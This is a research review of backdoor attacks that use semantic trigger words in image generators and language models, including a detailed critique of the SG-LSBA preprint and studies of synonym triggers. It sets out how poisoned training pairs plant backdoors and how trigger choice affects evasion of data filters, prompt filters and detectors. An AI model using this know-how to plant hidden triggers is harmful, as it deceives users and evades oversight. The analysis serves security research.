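# Semantic trigger phrases for backdoors in generative models: related, unrelated and combined words

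## Backdoors, word similarity and the three trigger designs

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone plants in a machine learning model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger can be a word, phrase or meaning, and the target is the output that the attacker wants the trigger to produce. On every other input the model works as its users expect, so they have little reason to look for a backdoor.

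Most early research concerned classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and there the target is a wrong label. Generative models, which write text or draw pictures, give an attacker more possible targets. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for backdoors in image generators, divides the targets into five kinds: one fixed picture, a patch stamped onto an otherwise normal picture, an added object, a swapped object and an added style.

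Older triggers were often rare words or non-Latin characters that look like Latin letters. An ordinary English word also works and draws less attention, but people use ordinary words all the time, and each innocent use risks activating the backdoor. *BadNL* (2020), a study of backdoors in language models, lists among its criteria for a good trigger that it overlaps little with clean data and is not a low-frequency word. These two requirements are in tension, and most ordinary-word triggers are designed to satisfy both.

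### How poisoned pairs plant a backdoor

An image generator learns from a large collection of pictures with captions. Training adjusts the model until its pictures fit the captions, and it does not distinguish planted patterns from real ones. A poisoned pair is a training example, such as an image and its caption, that someone has made to link the trigger to the target. If the word "glacier" repeatedly appears in the captions of pictures that contain a certain logo, the model learns to include the logo when it draws a glacier.

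Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022), in *Rickrolling the Artist*, treat backdoors as a special case of data poisoning, the manipulation of a model's training data before or during training. Adversarial examples, by contrast, exploit a finished model through its inputs alone. A backdoor attacker also has to preserve the model's normal behaviour, since a generator that draws badly on clean prompts may lead someone to inspect it. Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, did this by keeping the altered model's outputs close to those of a clean copy on captions without the trigger.

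Both teams worked on Stable Diffusion, a public text-to-image model whose structure matters for word triggers. Its text encoder first turns the prompt into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. A denoiser then starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the embeddings, and a decoder turns the result into a picture. The text encoder comes from CLIP, a model whose image and text encoders were trained together to match pictures with their captions.

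A backdoor can sit in the text encoder or the denoiser. Struppek and colleagues altered only the text encoder, so that it gave a triggered prompt the embedding of a different prompt, and the unmodified denoiser then generated an image matching that other prompt. Zhai and colleagues trained the denoiser and left the encoder unchanged. In both cases the trigger acts through an embedding, and words with similar meanings have similar embeddings, so a backdoor attached to one word may also be activated by words close to it in meaning.

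Researchers measure the result mainly by the attack success rate, the share of triggered prompts that produce the target. For a classifier they can simply count labels, but for an image generator they first need a way to judge whether each picture contains the target. Zhai and colleagues trained separate classifiers for this. Using the same trigger throughout, they reached at most 98.8% for a patch, 75.7% for an added style and 73% for a swapped object. Because rates differ this much between targets, success rates from papers with different targets should not be ranked together. Struppek and colleagues doubted that a single rate could describe a generator and compared embeddings instead.

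### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An embedding represents a word, phrase or image by a list of numbers so that similar items lie close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two embeddings **a** and **b**:

cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ × ‖**b**‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the products. The bottom multiplies their lengths. The result is 1 for two lists that point the same way, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for two that point in opposite directions.

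Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Let "coffee" be (3, 4), "cup" (4, 3) and "glacier" (−4, 3), which are invented vectors of length 5. The dot product of coffee and cup is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24, and the product of their lengths is 5×5 = 25, so their cosine similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. The dot product of coffee and glacier is −12 + 12 = 0, so their similarity is 0. Doubling coffee to (6, 8) would change neither result, because cosine similarity depends only on the vectors' directions.

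CLIP puts texts and images into one shared space, so cosine similarity can also compare a caption with a picture. The result is called the CLIP score. Zhai and colleagues compared each picture from a triggered prompt with a description of the target, where a high score means that the backdoor worked, and with the user's apparent request, where a low score means that the picture no longer matches it well. The score is graded, which helps when a picture only partly shows the target. However, a caption that is right about nearly everything in a picture and wrong about one detail will probably still score well.

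### WordNet and its two measures

WordNet offers another way to measure word similarity. It is a hand-built lexical database that links senses of English words by relations such as synonymy and "is a kind of". "Dog" has eight senses, including a frankfurter, an andiron and the verb "to chase", so anyone who reports a WordNet score has chosen a sense for each word, knowingly or not.

The documentation for NLTK, a Python language toolkit, lists the full chain of "is a kind of" links for "dog" in the animal sense. The chain runs from dog through canine, carnivore, placental, mammal, vertebrate, chordate, animal, organism, living thing, whole, object and physical entity to entity, the root. Cat links to feline, which joins the chain at carnivore.

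Path similarity is 1 divided by the number of senses on the shortest route between two senses, counting both ends. The route from dog to cat is dog, canine, carnivore, feline, cat. It has five senses, so the score is 1/5 = 0.2.

Wu-Palmer similarity takes account of how specific the shared ancestor is. MetaCPAN's *WordNet::Similarity::wup*, the manual page of a Perl module for the measure, gives the formula:

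similarity = 2 × depth(shared ancestor) / (depth(first sense) + depth(second sense))

The root has depth 1, and each level below it adds 1. Carnivore is at depth 12, and dog and cat are both at depth 14, so the score is 24/28, or 0.857. NLTK's *Sample usage for wordnet* lists the same two values for the pair.

Dog and cat score 0.2 by one measure and 0.857 by the other, though both measures use the same database. A similarity threshold for calling a trigger "close" therefore means little unless the paper names the measure.

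WordNet also leaves many pairs of words without a similarity score. Pedersen, Patwardhan and Michelizzi note in *WordNet::Similarity* that the "is a kind of" hierarchies cover only nouns and verbs and never cross between them. Measures based on these hierarchies therefore cannot compare a noun with a verb, and cannot score adjectives or adverbs at all. They also work poorly for pairs of verbs. "Hit" and "slap" score 0.142 by path and 0.25 by Wu-Palmer, because the two verbs have no common ancestor in WordNet and the software has to add a root to join them. Anyone who picked trigger words with these measures would be choosing mostly among nouns.

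### Likeness and association

Missing entries are one reason WordNet and embeddings disagree, but a deeper one is that two words can belong together without being alike. Coffee and cups have almost no properties in common, yet each brings the other to mind. In *SimLex-999*, Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2014) call this relation association and reserve "similarity" for words that are alike. They found that WordSim-353, then the most popular test set for word similarity, mixed the two. Its raters gave coffee and cup 6.8 out of 10, more than they gave car and train.

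The "is a kind of" measures capture only likeness. Hill and colleagues compared them with a large free-association experiment, in which people wrote down the first word that a cue brought to mind. When shown "refrigerator", 42% of people wrote "food", but the pair's Wu-Palmer similarity is only 0.235. For "sheriff" and "police", the figures are 33% and 0.133. Overall, the two scales agreed fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.65 (1 would mean identical rankings), but more than a tenth of the associated pairs had a Wu-Palmer score below 0.25. Pedersen and colleagues partly address this with separate relatedness measures, some of which compare WordNet's dictionary definitions and can link a verb such as "murder" to a noun such as "gun".

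Embeddings tend to reflect association more than similarity. A classic method such as word2vec trains each word's embedding to predict the words beside it, so words that appear in similar contexts, such as coffee and cup, end up with similar embeddings. Ranjan (2025), in *One Word Is Not Enough*, reports that embeddings of this older type correlate at 0.37 to 0.48 with human ratings of similarity and at 0.74 to 0.81 with ratings of relatedness.

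Newer models narrow the gap. The best similarity correlation that Ranjan obtained was 0.69, against 0.86 for relatedness. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that word representations from a large language model, compared by cosine similarity, correlate better with similarity (0.705) than with relatedness (0.668). But single words are awkward inputs for models designed for sentences. One commercial model in Ranjan's tests scored −0.07 on bare words and 0.59 when a short instruction preceded each word. The measured distance of a trigger word can therefore depend on how the experimenter presents it to the model.

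None of Ranjan's seven models is CLIP's text encoder, the one that matters most for image generators. CLIP learned from images and captions, and dogs and leashes often appear together in photographs, so association probably matters a lot in CLIP too.

### Three designs on one prompt

For example, the harmless prompt could be "a dog asleep on a sofa" and the target a company's logo in the corner of the picture.

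A related-word trigger is close in meaning or use to the harmless prompt around it. For a prompt about a dog, "cat" is related by likeness and "leash" by association. In WordNet, only "cat" would be close to "dog", because a leash is an artefact and shares only very general categories with a dog. An unrelated-word trigger is an ordinary word distant in meaning from the prompt, such as "glacier". A combined-word trigger consists of two or more words that must all be present, and these may be related to the prompt, unrelated to it or a mix of both.

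| Design | Trigger | Prompt that activates it |
|---|---|---|
| Related word | leash | a dog asleep on a sofa beside its leash |
| Unrelated word | glacier | a dog asleep on a sofa under a painting of a glacier |
| Combined words, mixed | leash and glacier | a dog asleep on a sofa beside its leash, under a painting of a glacier |

With the combined design, a prompt that mentions the leash but not the glacier contains only part of the trigger. This is called a partial trigger, and it should produce an ordinary picture. *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks* (2022) describes an earlier attack on text classifiers that likewise fires if and only if all of its trigger words appear in the input.

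A model does not learn that condition automatically. When Zhai and colleagues used the everyday phrase "I love diffusion" as a trigger, the target patch at first also appeared for prompts that contained only some of its words, because the model had learned to treat each fragment as sufficient. After they added fragments of the phrase without the patch to the training, the partial triggers stopped working in the examples they showed.

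The false trigger rate measures this kind of failure. It is the share of prompts without the full trigger that still produce the target. When the trigger is an ordinary word, a backdoor can have a false trigger rate of zero and still activate regularly for ordinary users, because the rate excludes prompts that contain the full trigger by accident. For example, if the trigger is "leash" and someone innocently asks for a dog with its leash, the resulting logo counts as a successful attack, not a false trigger.

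### Three distances

Papers on semantic triggers often call a trigger "close" or "distant" without saying to what. There are three possibilities, and they have different effects.

Related-word and unrelated-word triggers differ in how close the trigger is in meaning to the prompt, so the same word can be either kind. "Leash" is close to a prompt about a dog and far from one about a bowl of soup. An experimenter who adds the same trigger word to thousands of captions on mixed subjects is therefore testing both designs at once, and the average success rate will hide any difference between them.

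The distance from trigger to target is easy to overlook, but a trigger close to the target can inflate the measured success rate. Suppose the target were snowy scenery instead of a logo. "Glacier" would still be far from the sleeping dog, but it would be very near the target, and a clean model would often add snow to a prompt that mentions a glacier. Some of the measured successes would therefore occur even without a backdoor. Running the same triggered prompts through a clean model provides a baseline, and a success rate reported without one is suspect whenever the trigger and target are related. Closeness may also make the backdoor easier to plant, since training would only have to strengthen an existing link.

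The distance between the trigger's own words matters only in the combined design, where it affects how often they appear in the same prompt by chance. If two words each occur in one prompt in a thousand, independently of each other, both occur together in one prompt in a million. "Leash" and "trombone" may come near that figure, but people often mention "leash" and "collar" together, so that pair is certainly much more common. Accidental activation depends on how closely the words are associated, so cosine similarity should be a better guide to it than WordNet. Counts of how often two words share a caption would be better than either.

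### Four tests of stealthiness

Stealthiness is how well a backdoor evades detection by data filters, prompt filters, users and tests of normal behaviour. A trigger can evade one of these and be caught by another, so a claim that a design is "stealthy" should specify which ones it evades. The expectations below are based only on the definitions, and the experiments may contradict them.

Whoever assembles the training data can filter out pairs whose caption fits the image badly, such as those with a low CLIP score. If the image does not show the trigger word, this filter should catch an unrelated word more often than a related one. For example, a caption that mentions a glacier is a poor match for a photograph of a living room. The target may well matter more than the trigger, though, because an image dominated by something its caption never mentions is a mismatch under any design. A filter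 can also search the whole dataset for words that accompany suspiciously uniform images. Combined words should make that search much harder. Each word also appears in many clean pairs, which dilutes its statistics, and checking every two-word combination in a vocabulary of 10,000 words means checking about 50 million of them.

A prompt filter checks one prompt at a time and usually has no access to the poisoned pairs. A list of forbidden words is of little use, because a list containing "leash" would block every innocent request for one. The remaining option is to look for words that seem out of place in their sentence. Related words should pass this check, unrelated words should stand out more, and two unrelated words should stand out the most. Combined words are also less reliable than single words when the defence paraphrases prompts instead of inspecting them. If each word independently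 has an 80% chance of surviving a paraphrase, a two-word trigger survives only 64% of the time.

Struppek and colleagues note that an attacker could offer a tool that suggests extra words for users' prompts. If the prompt asks for a picture of a dog, "leash" would look like a helpful suggestion, while "glacier" would look strange. A combined trigger should be about as conspicuous as its strangest word. Even a trigger that looks natural does not hide the output, so if the target is a large logo, the first user who sees it will know that something is wrong.

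The three designs should rank in roughly the reverse order for avoiding accidental activation. A related word is by definition one that people tend to use in prompts about the same subject, so accidental activations should be frequent. Words with similar meanings might also activate the backdoor. Zhai and colleagues built a backdoor that turned dogs into cats when their trigger was present, and it also turned a "puppy" into a "kitty", although "puppy" had not appeared in its training. It generalised to a new object, not a new trigger, but this suggests that backdoors in image generators respond to meaning as well as spelling. An unrelated word, such as one about mountains, should cause fewer accidental activations in prompts about dogs, though not in prompts about mountains. Combined words should cause the fewest, provided that part of the trigger doesn't activate the backdoor on its own.

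Accidental triggering matters because routine quality tests are unlikely to expose a backdoor. One common test, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, and a lower score is better. On 10,000 ordinary captions, Zhai and colleagues measured 12.97 for the clean model and no more than 13.44 for any backdoored one. A tester is more likely to find the backdoor by using the trigger by chance and looking at the picture. A trigger word that occurs in one prompt in a thousand will appear about ten times in 10,000 test prompts. If the trigger is a pair of words that occur together in one prompt in a million, the chance that it appears at all in those 10,000 prompts is about 1%.

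## SG-LSBA: semantic triggers for Stable Diffusion

Pan, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic-Guided Latent Space Backdoor Attack*, tested all three trigger designs on Stable Diffusion. Their method, SG-LSBA, replaces words in a harmless prompt with ordinary phrases that act as triggers. They report success rates above 94% for every design and "exceptional stealthiness". The success rates have large caveats, and the stealthiness claim depends on a single measure of image quality.

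### Triggers that replace words

The preprint explicitly divides triggers into related, unrelated and combined designs. In its examples, "a beautiful sunset" becomes "a stunning sunset" (related), "a happy dog" becomes "a happy trigger" (unrelated), and "a scenic mountain landscape" becomes "a scenic triggered landscape" (combined).

In each example, the trigger replaces a word in the prompt instead of being added to it. Someone can add a leash to a prompt about a dog and still get a dog, but "a happy trigger" no longer mentions a dog. Even a clean model would generate something else, which makes the success rates harder to interpret.

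Another problem with the combined example is that "triggered" is its only new word, and the words around it are left over from the harmless prompt. Pan and colleagues describe a combined trigger as a mix of related and unrelated words, but nothing in their method trains the model to require both kinds, so "triggered" might well activate the backdoor on its own.

SG-LSBA chose related and unrelated words with two older kinds of word embedding, word2vec and GloVe, and used WordNet to check that the phrases were coherent and plausible. The paper gives no similarity threshold, no scores for the chosen words and no WordNet measure, so nobody could reconstruct the selection. WordNet's contribution is also unclear. It can link "beautiful" to adjectives with similar meanings, but it holds no information that would show that a whole phrase such as "a happy trigger" reads unnaturally.

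The preprint labels one swap inconsistently. A figure caption describes replacing "a pixel art" with "a painting" as a swap between similar phrases, but the later comparison of the three designs lists the same swap as the unrelated one. The first label seems better, since pixel art and paintings are both kinds of picture. If so, the comparison has no trigger truly distant from the prompt, except perhaps the word "trigger" inside the combined phrase.

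### Tying the trigger to the target

Stable Diffusion generates images in a latent space, a compressed representation that the decoder expands into a full picture at the end. The attacker defines a target in this space by collecting pictures that share the desired feature, such as a style. An image encoder turns each picture into a list of numbers, and the average of these lists becomes the target.

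A small learned function then changes the prompt's embedding before it reaches the denoiser. When the trigger is present, the changed embedding should steer the denoiser towards an image whose features are close to the target average. Although the name refers to latent space, the attack changes the image's latent representation only indirectly, through the text.

Training minimises a weighted sum of three terms. The trigger term penalises any movement of the trigger phrase's embedding from its original position, so that the phrase keeps its meaning. The feature term, which has the largest weight, plants the backdoor by penalising the distance between a triggered picture's features and the target average. The utility term preserves normal behaviour by penalising differences between the pictures that the altered and original models produce from harmless prompts.

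The trigger and feature terms conflict. If the trigger term fell to zero, the function would leave the phrase's embedding unchanged, and an unmodified denoiser would generate an ordinary image. But Pan and colleagues trained both the text encoder and the denoiser in their experiments, so it is impossible to tell from their results which part holds the backdoor.

This also contradicts their threat model, which describes an attacker who can send prompts to the model but cannot see or change its parameters. The experiments instead fit an attacker who downloads a public model, retrains it and passes it on. That threat is still realistic, since people often download models from strangers.

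No term specifically prevents synonyms or fragments of the trigger from activating the backdoor by accident. The utility term would discourage this if the harmless prompts included such phrases, but the preprint does not mention any. Zhai and colleagues had to include fragments in training to stop partial triggers from activating the backdoor.

### Four targets and their success rates

The experiments used small samples from three datasets: all 72 captioned pictures of a cartoon shark, 100 of 49,900 pixel-art characters and 200 of 14,900 pictures of clothes. The preprint does not name the version of Stable Diffusion. It reports one trigger for each of four kinds of target:

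| Target | Harmless words | Trigger | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One preset picture | a fat shark | a trigger | 98.82% |
| A preset picture placed inside a normal image | outer | interesting thing | 97.36% |
| A related image in another style | a fat shark | a fish | 99.52% |
| A style unrelated to the prompt | a pixel art | a painting | 99.90% |

Pan and colleagues call these four "baselines", but all are versions of their own attack. They did not test any earlier method for comparison, although Struppek and colleagues and Zhai and colleagues had both published theirs. No experiment therefore supports the abstract's claim that the attack outperforms existing methods.

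They also conclude from these figures that related words work better. The two highest rates do belong to "a fish" and "a painting", which they count as related here, but the targets and some of the datasets differ between rows. A style may simply be easier to produce, or easier for the classifier to recognise, than a small picture in the corner of an image.

How the preprint measured the rates is a bigger worry. It used an unnamed classifier, with no stated error rate, to judge whether each picture contained the target. The test prompts were 1,000 captions drawn at random from the test set of each dataset, yet the shark dataset has only 72 pictures, and the training had used all of them. The reported 98.82% also can't be a count out of 1,000, which would give a multiple of 0.1%. Perhaps it is an average of the classifier's confidence scores, or perhaps the number of prompts was different.

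The most important omission is the clean-model baseline. Replacing "a pixel art" with "a painting" asks for a different style, which a clean model will usually produce. The paper describes generating images with the original model but does not report how often the target appeared in them. Zhai and colleagues reached only 75.7% for an added style. The two experiments differ too much for a direct comparison, but a rate of 99.90% for a style makes the missing baseline more troubling.

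### The three designs compared

One experiment changes only the trigger and keeps the dataset (the pixel-art captions) and the target (the unrelated style) fixed. The last column gives the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) that the preprint reports for the same target, where lower is better.

| Design, as labelled in the preprint | Phrase | Attack success rate | "Semantic relevance" | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
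| None (harmless) | a pixel art | – | 100% | 114.09 |
| Related word | a pixelated image | 94.86% | 73.91% | 115.40 |
| Unrelated word | a painting | 99.81% | 68.48% | 124.8 |
| Combined words | a pixel trigger | 96.54% | 96.87% | 119.18 |

The "unrelated" phrase succeeded most often and the related one least often. With 1,000 prompts per phrase, chance variation in the prompts could explain the 1.7-point gap between the related and combined phrases, but not a gap of five percentage points. However, each design was tested with only one phrase, and the preprint mentions no repeated training runs, so the differences may come from these particular phrases rather than the designs.

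The trigger that Pan and colleagues label as related had the lowest success rate, which is evidence against their conclusion, drawn from the same figures, that semantic consistency between the trigger and the original text is important for success. The combined phrase ranked second of the three on success and first only on semantic relevance, although they write that combining related and unrelated words "further improves the attack performance".

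That score is hard to trust. The preprint defines it as the cosine similarity between the trigger phrase and a captioning model's description of each generated picture. A score of 100% for "a pixel art" would therefore require every description to match the phrase perfectly. The preprint's two tables also give the same score for "a painting", 68.48%, but different success rates, 99.90% and 99.81%. Both results would make sense if the score were instead the similarity between the trigger and the original words, which doesn't depend on the pictures.

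If that guess is right, the column gives the distance from trigger to prompt that the method section leaves out. It would also cast doubt on the labels, because the related and "unrelated" phrases would differ by only about five points, and the combined phrase, which shares the words "a pixel" with the original, would be the closest of all.

Close phrases may succeed less often because the model has to treat two similar inputs very differently, which the utility term works against. "A pixelated image" may have nearly the same embedding as the harmless phrase, while "a painting" would be farther away and easier to separate from it. Pan and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would also account for the FID figures, where the related phrase disturbed the model least and the "unrelated" one most.

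On Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, the sample captions displayed for the pixel-art dataset all begin with "a pixel art character with", followed by details such as the colour of the character's glasses. If the authors swapped the phrase inside full captions, the result was "a painting character with square black glasses", which stands out. And if every harmless training caption began with the same words, the model could have learned to produce the target whenever a caption began differently. A few prompts that began with "a sketch" or "a photo" would have tested this, but the preprint reports none.

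### How much of the stealthiness was tested

Pan and colleagues ran only one of the four tests of stealthiness, the test of normal behaviour. They did not try a data filter or a prompt filter, or ask users whether the prompts looked odd. They inferred from the design of the triggers that the triggers would be hard to detect.

Even the test of normal behaviour is hard to interpret. The preprint defines stealthiness as the FID between pictures from the original and altered models on harmless prompts. By that definition, the harmless case should score close to zero, because it would compare the original model with itself. It scores 114.09 for the style target and 47.04 for the preset picture, so the reported scores probably compare the generated pictures with the dataset's own. The preprint also doesn't specify whether the other scores come from harmless or triggered prompts. Harmless prompts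 seem more likely, since a backdoor that draws the same picture every time should score very badly on triggered ones.

If so, the damage is modest but not exceptionally small. For the preset picture, FID rose from 47.04 to 50.12 with related words, 51.43 with combined words and 54.84 (a 17% increase) with unrelated words. For the style target, it rose by 1% to 9%. The largest increase in the experiments of Zhai and colleagues was under 4%. FID depends heavily on the images and their number, so these figures don't rank the two attacks, but they don't support the word "exceptional" either.

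For both targets, related words raised FID least, followed by combined words and then unrelated words. This is probably the most useful result in the preprint. Together with the success rates, it suggests that a more closely related trigger works slightly less often but changes the model's ordinary output less. Pan and colleagues also write that semantic triggers beat random words, but their table contains no random-word condition.

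An average over harmless prompts can also hide local damage. In *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, Chen and Zhu (2026) tested backdoored text encoders separately on harmless prompts close to the target. When an attack using Struppek and colleagues' method targeted a black-and-white style, the embeddings of these prompts shifted 9.43 times as much as those of neutral prompts. In one example, a prompt without the trigger asked for a black-and-white photo of a cat and produced a colour picture. General test sets contain so few prompts close to the target that the average barely changes. SG-LSBA also alters the text encoder and has style targets, so it could have the same fault without a visible effect on FID.

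Accidental activation is a more obvious risk, because "a painting" and "a fish" are ordinary requests to an image generator. If the backdoor responds to "a painting" in any prompt, a user who asks for a painting of a lighthouse will trigger it, which could happen many times a day on a popular service. If it responds only when the phrase opens a caption about a pixel-art character, accidents will be rare, but the attacker will also have few chances to use it. The preprint reports no false trigger rate and no test on prompts from outside its three datasets.

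*UFID* (2024), a detector for image generators that checks individual inputs for triggers, appeared in April. *T2IShield* (2024), another such detector, came out in July, the same month as SG-LSBA, so its absence from the experiments is understandable. *T2IShield* examines cross-attention maps, which show how strongly each word of the prompt influences each part of the picture. A trigger tends to make the maps of different words look alike, and the detector searches for this similarity.

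The later paper *BadBlocks* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with SG-LSBA, gives some idea of how detectable SG-LSBA's trigger words would be. Wu, Pan and colleagues planted several triggers with Struppek and colleagues' method and ran one of *T2IShield*'s tests on them. The test flagged the plain word "trigger", which SG-LSBA also uses, 97.10% of the time, and "zebra apple", a pair of unrelated words, 96.77% of the time. The rates for three look-alike characters were between 94% and 98%.

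So ordinary words gave no protection against this detector, because a word that looks innocent to a person can still leave a clear trace inside the model. The result does not transfer directly to SG-LSBA, which plants its backdoor differently. Wu and colleagues also found that detection can fall sharply when an attacker changes how the backdoor is planted. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that a phrase is stealthy just because it looks natural.

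### An early preprint without a sequel

SG-LSBA is a preprint on EasyChair, which intends its preprints for the rapid circulation of results, and it reads like an early draft. Its errors include listing DALL-E and Midjourney as open-source Stable Diffusion models. EasyChair's page for the preprint shows no later published version. Pan and colleagues promised to make their code public, but nobody seems to have published a replication.

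In a later paper from the same team, *Gungnir*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025) used the visual style of an input image as the trigger, and it evaded the detectors they tried. They cite SG-LSBA as a technical report but leave it out of their comparison with earlier attacks. They also assume from the start that the attacker can alter the training process, as SG-LSBA's experiments required. In *STEDiff*, also from the team, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) worked on planting backdoors faster and on defending against them. Their detector found up to 99.8% of backdoors by looking for traces in the model's weights and across its denoising steps, so it does not depend on whether the trigger looks natural in a prompt.

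## Synonym triggers in language models

Pan and colleagues never checked whether a synonym of a trigger phrase would also activate their backdoor. This is easier to test in language models, where a researcher can swap one word and count how many answers change. The earliest work on synonyms instead tested whether swapping in a near-synonym could itself serve as the trigger.

### A rare near-synonym as the trigger

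*BadNL* tested synonym triggers in 2020. Its main experiments used classifiers that rate how positive a review is, so the target was a label rather than text. The simplest word trigger was one fixed word in every poisoned review. It worked almost every time, but anyone who read the training data would see the word repeated.

The "Thesaurus" version replaces a word in the review with the rarest of its nearest neighbours, so there is no fixed trigger word. It finds the neighbours using GloVe or the embeddings of BERT, an early transformer language model. In one example, "ideas" becomes "concepts". When the replaced word was at the end of the text, the swap produced the target label for 96.7% of IMDB film reviews, 93.3% of Amazon product reviews and 90.0% of the one-sentence film reviews in SST-5. Accuracy on clean reviews barely changed. However, half of the training examples in these experiments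 were poisoned, far more than an outsider could normally insert.

The substitute differs from review to review, so the classifier can't have memorised one word. *BadNL* suggests that the classifier learned to link rare wording to the target. If so, the substitute's meaning doesn't help activate this backdoor, and the embeddings only keep the altered sentence readable.

A second variant, "MixUp", supports this reading. It blends the embedding of a word that would suit the gap with the embedding of a hidden trigger word, then uses a real word close to the blend. With an even blend, the attack succeeded on about 96% of IMDB reviews when the word was placed at the start or end of the text. Without the hidden word, the rate fell to 50.3%. IMDB has only two labels, and *BadNL*'s examples include reviews that already had the target label, so 50.3% may mean that words chosen only to fit their context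 created no backdoor.

The neighbours are also less synonymous than the name "Thesaurus" implies. In *BadNL*'s own examples, "much" becomes "crowded" and "offers" becomes "denies", which turns a compliment about "a breath of the fresh air" into its opposite. Opposites often appear in similar contexts, so their embeddings can be close. Crowd workers still judged that the two swapping methods preserved meaning much better than a fixed random word, which is a weak baseline.

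### The frequency trade-off

*BadNL* also tested how a trigger's frequency affects the backdoor. A common trigger is hard to notice, but it causes accidental activations. It is also harder to plant, because it often appears in training examples with ordinary labels.

The clearest figures come from a trigger that was a verb tense instead of a word. *BadNL* first used a very rare tense ("will have been managing") and then the present perfect, which appears in 44% of IMDB reviews. Switching to the present perfect lowered both attack success and clean accuracy by about 10% on IMDB. On SST-5, where only 5.3% of reviews contain the present perfect, attack success fell by 0.5%.

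The effect was smaller with words. *BadNL* tried five hidden words in the MixUp version on SST-5, from "film", which occurs 1,162 times in the dataset, to rare ones such as "colorful". The attack success rate stayed above 95% for all five at the start and end of the text, and was slightly higher for the rare ones. However, MixUp never inserts the hidden word itself, so this is a weak test of very common words as triggers.

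Only one of *BadNL*'s experiments involved a generative model, a translator from English to German. The backdoor was meant to add an extra German sentence to the end of the translation. The Thesaurus swap succeeded 73% of the time, while the other methods intended to preserve meaning succeeded more than 90% of the time.

### "Give your honest opinion"

Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, tested whether synonyms activate a backdoor planted with one fixed phrase. They fine-tuned FLAN-T5-small, an 80-million-parameter model that follows written instructions, to classify reviews as positive or negative. Some of the positive reviews in the training data ended with "Give your honest opinion." These reviews kept their correct labels, so checking the labels would not reveal the attack. The model learned to treat the phrase as a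 sign of a positive review.

Raghuram and colleagues then added the phrase to negative reviews and counted how many the model called positive. They repeated the test with three synonyms in place of "honest", and once without the adjective. The table gives the percentage of reviews the model called positive in each test.

| Phrase added to the review | SST2 (short film reviews) | IMDB (long film reviews) | Yelp (restaurants) | Amazon (products) |
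|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give your honest opinion | 100 | 100 | 99.98 | 99.99 |
| Give your truthful opinion | 99.67 | 96.42 | 93.56 | 93.35 |
| Give your sincere opinion | 99.78 | 95.74 | 96.65 | 95.78 |
| Give your candid opinion | 95.61 | 74.09 | 66.70 | 67.17 |
| Give your opinion | 64.47 | 24.15 | 17.75 | 21.95 |
| Give your honest opinion, model without a backdoor | 16.45 | 6.98 | 4.54 | 6.30 |

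The last row is the clean-model baseline that SG-LSBA lacked, and it rules out the explanation that the phrase works simply because it sounds positive. The row above it shows that the phrase without an adjective still activated the backdoor fairly often, especially on SST2, so the surrounding words account for part of each synonym's success. On the other three datasets, most of the effect depended on the adjective. For Amazon reviews, adding "truthful" raised the rate from about 22% to 93%.

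Including an unrelated adjective would have made the test much stronger. If "Give your brief opinion" had also scored above 90%, that would mean the model had learned to accept any adjective in that position, and the similarity between "honest" and "truthful" would not explain the result.

Raghuram and colleagues planted a backdoor triggered by "tell me seriously", then replaced the adverb with synonyms. On Yelp reviews, the original phrase succeeded 84.97% of the time, "earnestly" 69.80%, "sincerely" 52.40% and "solemnly" only 7.81%. The paper's text lists "solemnly" among the synonyms with high success rates, but in its table the word never exceeds 16.34% on any of the four datasets. This failure is more useful than the successes because it shows that this backdoor did not respond to just any adverb, and that even a synonym listed in a thesaurus may not work.

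All these figures come from one small model and a task with two possible answers. Raghuram and colleagues report similar trends in a version about ten times larger, but give no synonym results for it.

### Why a neighbouring word can work

Raghuram and colleagues suggest that synonyms work because their embeddings lie close together. They did not measure these distances, but the idea is easy to make precise in a simplified model.

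Suppose that training leaves the model with a direction **w**, and that the target becomes more likely as the dot product of **w** with a word's embedding rises. If the trigger word has the embedding **e** and a synonym has **e′**, their scores differ by

**w** · (**e′** − **e**), which is never larger in size than ‖**w**‖ × ‖**e′** − **e**‖

A synonym with almost the same embedding as the trigger must therefore get almost the same score. If **w** points along **e** and all embeddings have the same length, each word's score is the trigger's score multiplied by the cosine similarity between the two words. If the backdoor activates at 70% of the trigger's score, a word with similarity 0.9 would activate it and one with similarity 0.3 would not.

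A real language model has many layers and adjusts each word's representation to its context, so no single direction determines the outcome. Still, the sketch fits the gradual decline from "sincere" to "candid". It would also fit "solemnly" if that word lies farther from "seriously" than the other two. Plotting success against cosine similarity for a few dozen words would settle the question with fairly little effort.

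Training also does little to teach the model to distinguish a trigger from its synonyms. If "Give your truthful opinion" never appears in a clean example, the model is never penalised for reacting to it. The same gap explains why fragments of Zhai and colleagues' trigger phrase worked at first.

### Unseen synonyms in a robot's instructions

Synonyms can also activate a backdoor planted without changing the model's weights. In *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) studied systems in which a language model turns instructions into short programs for a robot to run. The model learns the task from a few worked examples in its input, and the attacker poisons some of them. When an instruction contains a trigger word, the model writes a program with a hidden flaw that takes effect only if the robot's camera sees a certain object.

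Liu and colleagues used "slowly", "gradually" and "carefully" as trigger words for a small wheeled robot. These are related-word triggers, since people often use them in driving instructions. The researchers chose a set of similar words so that ordinary users would activate the backdoor, although this would be a weakness for an attacker who wanted to stay hidden.

The three words in the poisoned examples succeeded in 100%, 95% and 90% of tests. Two words that weren't in the examples did somewhat worse. "Slower" succeeded in 85% of tests and "tardily" in 75%. If each figure comes from 20 runs, as in the main tests of this robot, "slower" succeeded in only one run fewer than "carefully", the lowest-scoring of the three poisoned words, and "tardily" in only three fewer.

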